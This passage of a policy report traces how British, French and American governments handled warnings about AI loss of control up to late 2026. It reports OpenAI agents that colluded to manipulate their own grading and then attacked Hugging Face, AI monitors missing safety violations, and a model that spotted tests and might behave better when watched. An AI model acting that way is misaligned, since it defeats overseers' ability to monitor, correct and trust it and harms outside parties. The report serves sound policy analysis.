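The government had arguably carried out four of the eight recommendations: the money for the institute, the money for regulators, the guidance and the support for checking firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) also found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The recommendation most closely related to the danger of losing control, to expand the institute, was one of the four, but it asked ministers to continue something they already had. Clifford did not recommend limits on training or licences for developers, so the score doesn't show how Britain would have treated those proposals.

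Elsewhere in the plan, the government had designated five AI Growth Zones for data centres, switched on a new supercomputer in Bristol and set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million for British companies. It defines "met" generously, counting promises that ministers have begun to keep as well as finished work. For instance, ministers count the Growth Zones as an achievement but list taking them "from designation to delivery" among the tasks ahead. The government is also assessing its own progress. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) acknowledged that private money had arrived but questioned whether the infrastructure was keeping up.

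Even with these reservations, the plan did far better than Gladstone's. It had a problem to address and political support from the start. Labour had come to power in July 2024 promising growth and needed ways to produce it. Clifford was already advising the government when he wrote the plan, and ministers accepted it on the day they published it.

### Do reports succeed when they match what a government already wants?

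The British and American cases suggest that governments adopt the advice they wanted to hear. This explanation is circular if the only evidence of what a government wanted is what it adopted. The terms on which it commissioned the report are better evidence because they were set before it received the advice.

| Report | Main requests | What followed | Fit with the government's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
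| NSCAI (2021) | Talent, research, chips, readiness against China | Many proposals in defence acts; $32 billion a year still only a goal in 2024 | Close |
| Gladstone AI (2024) | Licences, computing limits, liability | No public response; no licensing law | Poor |
| French AI commission (2024) | Investment, training, computing power, evaluation of AI | A new phase of the national strategy, with far less public money | Close |
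| AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | Computing power, skills, use of AI in public services | 38 of 50 actions met after a year, by the government's count | Close |
| International AI Safety Report (2025, 2026) | None; it assesses evidence | Shared reference for governments; no duty to act | Not applicable |

France is the strongest counterexample to this explanation. Borne had asked for a plan to put France among the leading countries in AI, and the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) provided one with 25 recommendations, each with a cost and a lead ministry. Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion led the work. They proposed about €5 billion of public investment a year for five years, or 0.3% of public spending, and estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to the economy after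 ten years.

The report was also reassuring about the dangers of AI, which made it even more convenient for a government seeking growth. Under the heading "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", the commissioners compared present fears to the panic over electricity around 1900. They wrote that today's systems "will not lead to the end of humanity" and that an existential threat was hypothetical and might never materialise.

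In February 2025, as Paris prepared to host an international AI summit, the French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) set out the next phase of the national strategy. In his preface, Prime Minister François Bayrou described the Chinese model DeepSeek as a meteorite that had restarted the race. The document's chapters on computing infrastructure, talent, public services and training closely follow the commission's themes. The commission's plan was ready when the government had a problem to address and a leader who wanted to act.

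Public funding still fell far short of the proposal. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, found that the state had committed about €280 million a year to its AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, against €520 million planned. The amounts announced for the next phase appeared to be well below even these. By the end of June 2025, the state had spent only 35% of the credits for 2023 to 2025. The commission's €5 billion covers more than the strategy does, including the digital transformation of public services, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that difference in scope is not enough to explain the gap.

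The auditors blame growing pressure on public finances, among other things. Kingdon treated the budget as a constraint that can stop a proposal everyone likes. This seems to have happened in France, as it did to the NSCAI's $32 billion proposal. A report can therefore fail even when it agrees with the government's aims. Turnover in government can't have helped either, since Borne had left office two months before the commission delivered its report to President Emmanuel Macron in March 2024.

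None of these reports clearly persuaded a government to do something it had not wanted to do, but one French recommendation comes close. The commissioners played down the risk of extinction but wrote that it called for vigilance and that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced AI systems to anticipate new risks. They allotted €15 million over five years to evaluating AI, less than a thousandth of the total, and warned against concentrating enforcement of the EU's AI Act in a single national safety office. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, as a partnership of existing public bodies.

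A commission asked to promote growth thus argued for a safety measure, and the state adopted something very similar. But the evidence that the report caused this is weak. In May 2024, two months after receiving the report, France had joined other governments at a summit in Seoul in promising to cooperate on AI safety science, and it wanted a credible institution before it hosted the next summit. The measure was also inexpensive and imposed no new duty on companies. Gladstone's plan included similarly modest steps, such as educating officials and writing contingency plans, but readers remembered the training ban.

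The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the problem of fit by making no recommendations. In Kingdon's terms, it assesses the problem without proposing policies. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the 2025 and 2026 editions. Governments that disagree about regulation can all use an assessment of the evidence, which helps to explain how experts nominated by some thirty countries could contribute to the report.

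The International AI Safety Report makes no policy proposals, so no government can be said to have adopted or rejected it, and its influence is hard to measure. The first edition appeared in January 2025, days before the Paris summit, where the hosts gave more attention to investment than to extreme risks. The summit did not refute the report's findings, but political priorities had changed, and the report gave sympathetic ministers no proposal to put forward. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had more direct influence as one of the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, where he could help turn a view of the evidence into commitments for companies.

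## How did existential risk enter British policy?

Concern about existential risk reached the British government mainly through talks between prime ministers and the heads of AI companies. Rishi Sunak took up the subject in 2023. The Labour government that followed prioritised growth and security, and Andy Burnham returned to existential risk in autumn 2026. Britain now has an institute that tests the most capable models, but no law that requires developers to prevent loss of control.

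### Sunak and the Bletchley summit, 2023

The Conservative government's March 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The official account of the meeting lists disinformation, national security and existential threats among the risks they discussed. Six days later the three executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

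Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit. He said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, and he mentioned superintelligence, but he told people not to lose sleep over it. He would not rush to regulate, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he offered an institute to study the problem.

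The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does something its makers did not want. They did not mention extinction. They promised to cooperate on research and to meet again, but took on no enforceable duties. Several companies separately and voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models before release.

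Critics of the new AI Safety Institute thought it would slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work, according to Eastern Eye. Sunak's answer, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), is that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute moved Britain to step 4 (a body with a mandate) on the five-step scale. But because Sunak had postponed legislation, it could assess only what companies chose to share.

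### Growth, security and a missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, the new Labour government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". No bill followed. Ministers delayed the legislation, reportedly in part to avoid a quarrel with the new Trump administration, and in mid-2025 they postponed it again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

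Growth then replaced existential risk as the focus of British AI policy. Ministers accepted Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and a month later Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Within days the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

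The AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control after its change of name. In March 2025 it published its approach to technical solutions for both that risk and misuse. The new name may even have protected this research, since a minister can defend spending on security without mentioning human extinction. The loss of the bill, which would have taken Britain to step 5, was more serious than the change of name.

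### The call for a ban

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. The same month, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a select committee asked whether, after the attack, the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were enough or was considering statutory requirements. The committee was also concerned that Clifford, who had written the government's growth plan, had accepted a global lobbying role. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* urged the new government to prepare for the possibility that even the creators of the most advanced systems could not reliably control them.

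Warnings of extinction from two people from Anthropic then made headlines. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that his post reached 175 million views. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the risk above 10%. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham, asked about these warnings in the Commons, acknowledged "risks to national security". He was answering a question about extinction in the language used in 2025.

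On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, presented an Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Its central provision would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", as quoted in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Because the ban covers operation as well as development, it would on its face apply to a system that a company trained abroad and ran in a British data centre. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Washington had a bill with the same aim.

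On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of Sobel's bill, in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. Stan quotes their request for "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat. The signatories, too, were using the language of security, but to argue for a prohibition.

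The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, although it was exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. Three days after the letter, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called instead for a comprehensive AI bill with a new statutory oversight regime, because it considered existing law inadequate for the technology, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). A minister who wanted to legislate would have had to choose between a narrow ban on superintelligent AI, which does not yet exist, and a broad law covering systems already in use.

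### The government's case against a ban

At the Labour conference in late September, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

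John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, answered that this overstated English law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but no law forbids training on licensed material. The courts have barely tested such suits. Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator, then abandoned that part of the case after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain. The point about data centres is awkward for the government, which has designated five growth zones to attract them. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain anyway, the country would lose very little by banning it.

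Narayan also doubted the argument that AI could cause extinction. He told Ahmed that anyone should take seriously the fears of people who work in the laboratories, but that he was "much more focused" on cyber-attacks. He also worried about biological and chemical weapons and about models that go beyond their instructions. He said that turning any of this into an existential question required "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe". But Bostrom's argument holds even if extinction is unlikely, and Narayan did not say how unlikely he thought it was.

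The more persuasive objection is that Britain could not contain AI by acting alone. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister pointed out that developers increasingly distribute capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself. The leading companies are also mostly American, and a British prohibition would not stop them from training models in the United States. Sobel's supporters had anticipated this, so they also asked for an international agreement. Burnham accepted that part of the request. At the United Nations in September he offered Britain as an honest broker, and he told his party conference that AI would be "centre stage" during the G20 presidency. The difficulty is that the United States belongs to the G20, and Donald Trump had called talk of AI risks a hoax. The White House had also reportedly warned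 other members to keep their "hands off" new global regulation.

Finally, Narayan argued that law achieves little without institutions. His example was the British factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills because earlier laws to protect child workers had gone unenforced. The example only partly supports him, because the Act that created the inspectors also gave them power to enter factories. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical specialists but no comparable power.

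### The measures of 12 October

The weakness of voluntary access had become clear that autumn. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and further reports followed that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

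Narayan first addressed the institute's access to models before their release in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), his written statement to Parliament on the day of his speech. The statement describes weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to keep that access, including at a gathering the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan wrote that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By late November the institute had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The talks had restored at least some access, but the companies had kept the right to refuse it.

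The other measures were at different stages. Experts in the Government Cyber Unit had already used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code across 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. The government was still "developing" its plans for responding to AI agents that cause serious harm. It would "explore" how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what AI companies say about their systems. It was also "considering" whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, against loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting.

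That last idea brought loss of control closer to British law than any ministerial proposal since the bill promised in 2024. The bill mainly covers operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, which would have had to report incidents in which AI nearly harmed them. The idea would not necessarily have placed duties on AI developers.

In the speech, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He did not explain whether he meant superintelligence in the usual sense or was using the new official American term. The usual sense would seem inconsistent with his remark two weeks earlier that nobody could build it in Britain.

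Backbenchers continued to press for action. On 26 October, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use a Commons debate that day to call for limits on the development of superintelligent AI and for an international agreement. In mid-November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quoted him as saying "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can".

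Sobel's bill was due to have its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. Backbench bills get only a few Fridays a year, and those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule come after others with priority. If time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by calling "object". It is unclear whether the Commons reached Sobel's bill that day. Ministers had not adopted it, since the policy Downing Street announced on 30 November contains no ban.

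### The institute's letter to Burnham

In the last week of November, a cyber-attack forced services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November. The next day he received a four-page letter about recursive self-improvement from the AI Security Institute's director and its director of research, and he had it published on the Monday. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) thought the prospect of recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

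They began with evidence that AI already does much of the work of building AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), a summary on a German blog, adds that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

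These numbers come from companies whose value depends on the power of their models, and each company chose its own measure. The letter also drew on METR, an independent organisation that tests AI and had seen Anthropic's internal data. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. On that estimate, AI use alone would have raised the rate to more than 1.5 times its earlier level. That is a large effect, but people still take part in the research, and well-specified tasks are the easiest kind for AI.

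In its own cyber security tests, the institute had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

De Zoete and Burnikell then wrote that no known method can ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". Checking a model's behaviour afterwards is also getting harder. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitors flagged some 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of those.

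The monitors are themselves AI models. When the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known safety violations. It missed 51% when it was also shown the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because a plausible explanation makes a violation look innocent. The same model suspected in 85% of test runs that it was being tested, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so good results are weaker evidence of safety than they used to be.

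The directors also had a real case, the attack on Hugging Face in July. Some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own grading, and about 700 of them went on to attack the platform. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The incident comes close to the definition of loss of control in an ordinary working environment, though people did regain control.

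De Zoete and Burnikell believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In the same sentence they mention "potentially significant consequences for harm", but not extinction. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a further warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". The American committee of 2016 had counted on a warning in time, but if de Zoete and Burnikell are right, a government that waits for proof may get it too late to act on it.

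### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham presented these findings to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He added that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

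The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
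- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They go further than the Bletchley Declaration on prompt incident reporting and outside checks. But they would let a company automate its research as fast as it liked, provided that people could still intervene. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, had by then called for a stricter rule than the prime minister's: legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

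The timetable is slow compared with the problem the letter describes. The G20 leaders meet in Britain in November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by then. As a first step, the institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

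Two days after Burnham's appearance, Narayan suggested he was worried that AI could cause human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). Nine weeks earlier he had spoken of "logical loops". The institute's letter may have changed his mind, or he may have followed the prime minister. His remark changed the government's stance more than its response, since it gave nobody a new task.

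In Kingdon's terms, the cyber-attack helped to open a policy window, but it raised a somewhat different problem from the one in the letter. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. That would be misuse by people, which better cyber defences can reduce. Loss of control needs other remedies, but much of what the government could offer immediately was cyber defence.

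### What the government has funded or put into law

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models by the AI Security Institute | Funded and under way; companies decide whether to give access |
| Use of AI to find weaknesses in government software | Two pilots with results; extension announced |
| Response plan for serious incidents with AI agents | In preparation |
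| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament |
| Four guardrails and Manchester Compact | Proposed to other governments |
| Binding rules for the most powerful models, promised in 2024 | No law |
| Ban on superintelligence | Government opposed |

The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the last spending review. The Prime Minister's Office did not break down the £500 million by purpose, so nobody outside government can tell how much will go to research on loss of control.

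The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to legislation on existential risk. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and raise fines. In October ministers considered adding protection against loss of control of AI, but the amendment that Downing Street announced on 30 November instead concerns a review of whether the rules should also cover government services.

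Breese had argued in October that the government wanted to lead the world on AI safety but could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address. Narayan's statements support this. Within ten weeks he described superintelligence as effectively banned, as the age Britain was entering and, by implication, as a possible cause of extinction. The government's policy has been more consistent than its minister's language. It has paid for testing, sought international standards and refused a ban, but it has not decided whether companies should have to do anything. The ai-monitor blog adds that even a conventional law might apply too late, because companies use their best models internally for months before release, and rules that begin when a product goes on sale would not cover that period.

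An exchange between Parliament and Anthropic shows how much still depends on the companies. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic why METR's report on its research contained redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give MPs the full report, because the missing passages could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

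## How has the United States government treated warnings about extreme risk?

Most of the companies that Britain has to ask for access are American. For almost fifteen months, the US government could require them to provide information, under a requirement that Joe Biden imposed in October 2023 and Donald Trump ended on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Trump has since dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a hoax. But he has also told federal agencies to measure how well frontier models can hack and to make sure that the military's own AI stays controllable.

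### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered subjects from civil rights to visas for engineers. Its rule on the most dangerous models relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president require information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order brought loss of control into a binding federal rule by listing it among three examples of such a threat: a model might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyber-attacks, or permit the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

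Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce wrote a better definition. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an operation being a single sum such as an addition or a multiplication. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that it reads in training. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was written for the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, Biden set the threshold a thousand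 times lower.

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report them too. Such a cluster would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full speed, and several weeks in practice. The Commerce Department would therefore know who was able to train a model using that much computation, even if a developer didn't report doing so.

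Developers above the threshold had to report to the government on their training plans, their protection against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Biden's order did not let Commerce stop a company from releasing a model, even one that had failed every test. The order is still at step 5 (binding rules) on the five-step scale, though it required little of developers. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

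In National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, Biden also asked the government's AI safety institute to test at least two frontier models before release, if their makers agreed. The testers were to check whether a model could help with cyber-attacks or with biological or chemical weapons, whether it could carry out malicious acts on its own, and whether it could automate the development of other dangerous models, which is close to recursive self-improvement.

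Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting requirement. He objected to the burden on companies. Three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and to write an action plan. He took more than 16 months to replace the revoked order with a fuller one of his own, according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026).

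### What the Action Plan kept and dropped

Despite its title, *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept parts of Biden's approach. Officials wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, and assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate them. They also called for screening orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to build a dangerous virus.

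Officials even kept research on control in the plan, which calls for a programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems and resistance to attack. Officials conceded that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This concerned them because such a model is hard to use in defence, where lives depend on it.

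The plan did not bring back any duty on developers, who would be tested "in partnership" with the government. It listed cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security weaknesses as dangers to test for, but omitted AI that evades human control, which Biden had named alongside the first two. The administration does not seem to regard the testing as a large part of the plan. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet from June 2026, summed up the whole plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations".

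### The turn through national security, 2026

On 20 March 2026 the administration published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that earlier documents had set out strategy, whereas in this one the administration explicitly asked Congress for laws. The framework contains more than two dozen recommendations in seven sections, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

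The White House's recommendations do not bind Congress, but if Congress followed them, they would leave little room for a law on extreme risk. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, note that the White House warned against vague standards and open-ended liability. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) quotes the advice that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". That would rule out the licensing agency Gladstone AI proposed to the State Department. The administration also wanted Congress to limit state AI laws, and California's is one of the few that require companies to report loss of control over AI systems.

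DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists national security as a topic, along with online scams and energy prices. The White House's later *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* names the "most pressing policy topics" in the framework, from protecting children to training workers, but does not include national security.

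By May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the administration was moving, "inconsistently and ambiguously", towards the view that the country must understand and test frontier AI to dominate it. They attributed this shift to concern about hacking, and perhaps about biological weapons. The two law scholars suggested two further uses of the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's rule. The president could survey the leading laboratories every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally. He could also sponsor agreements among the laboratories not to deploy models with certain abilities, and this sponsorship would protect them from antitrust suits.

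Trump took up neither idea in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about cyber defence. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

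Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Agencies therefore should not interpret the order as letting them require one, but Congress could still create a licensing requirement.

The order relies heavily on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 people, to earlier cuts and planned to refill just over 300 posts.

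Three days later Trump signed a directive for the military and intelligence services. The directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, which had formally stayed in force until then. The new memorandum's main aim is speed, and it requires agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called it a decisive shift away from putting cautious governance first.

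NSPM-11 also comes closer than any other current document to the language of loss of control. It requires every AI system these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is nearly the opposite of loss of control. Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which researchers call alignment. Agencies must prioritize research on both.

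Reactions to the memorandum had little to do with extreme risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the updated military policies and the hiring of technical experts (*White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC objected that Trump paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

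### Which provisions would matter if AI escaped control?

| Provision | Use against loss of control | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs (Order 14110) | Early warning, with test results | Developers, until January 2025 |
| Classified cyber benchmark (Order 14409) | Identifies models able to break into other systems | Federal agencies |
| Access for up to 30 days (Order 14409) | Time to study a model before others get it | Nobody; developers may volunteer |
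| Shared clearinghouse for software weaknesses (Order 14409) | Closes holes that an escaped system could use | Agencies must set it up; companies may join |
| Controllable and steerable systems (NSPM-11) | Direct, but only for AI used in national security | Agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
| Research on controllability (NSPM-11) | Direct | Agencies |
| Ban on suppliers disabling or changing a system without approval (NSPM-11) | Could delay an emergency shutdown | Suppliers, through their contracts |

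The last provision addresses a different fear, that a company might switch off an AI system in the middle of a military operation. Under NSPM-11, the developer may not disable or materially modify a system that soldiers depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The dispute behind this rule is real, since the Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic a security risk. But the developer is often best placed to notice that its model has begun to behave dangerously. The rule does little harm if the government answers quickly, but a slow answer would delay the developer in stopping a dangerous system.

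In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while working inside OpenAI on tasks that it was grading. The attack showed gaps in the other measures. Neither directive gives the government a right to inspect a model in internal use, and the voluntary access period is tied to a planned release. Neither directive required OpenAI to report the attack. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law punishes people who do so knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove if nobody ordered the attack. The clearinghouse could have helped Hugging Face only if it had found the weakness before the agents did.

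The choice of a cyber benchmark leaves another gap. A model that is excellent at AI research or at deceiving its supervisors, but only moderately good at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. These abilities tend to improve together, so a cyber test will probably catch most of the strongest models. The NSA would then learn from the test that a model can break into a network, but not whether it is likely to do so without being asked.

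### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump still sounded open to new rules. On 29 July he told reporters that his administration was looking at AI and at controls on it, while making sure the United States kept its lead (Sen, 2026, *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach*).

Trump's tone changed after the warnings of September. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him that weekend. Trump first blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On Monday he wrote a series of posts dismissing as a hoax the idea that AI would take over and destroy humanity. In one he declared, "I am the Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, 2026, *Truth Social posts*). The same day he telephoned a technology conference in Los Angeles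 and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

Trump gave several reasons for dismissing the warnings, none of which concerned the technology. He compared them to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, argued that only China would gain from a slowdown, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That last point might support the opposite conclusion, since people rarely ask for rules that could ruin them unless they are worried.

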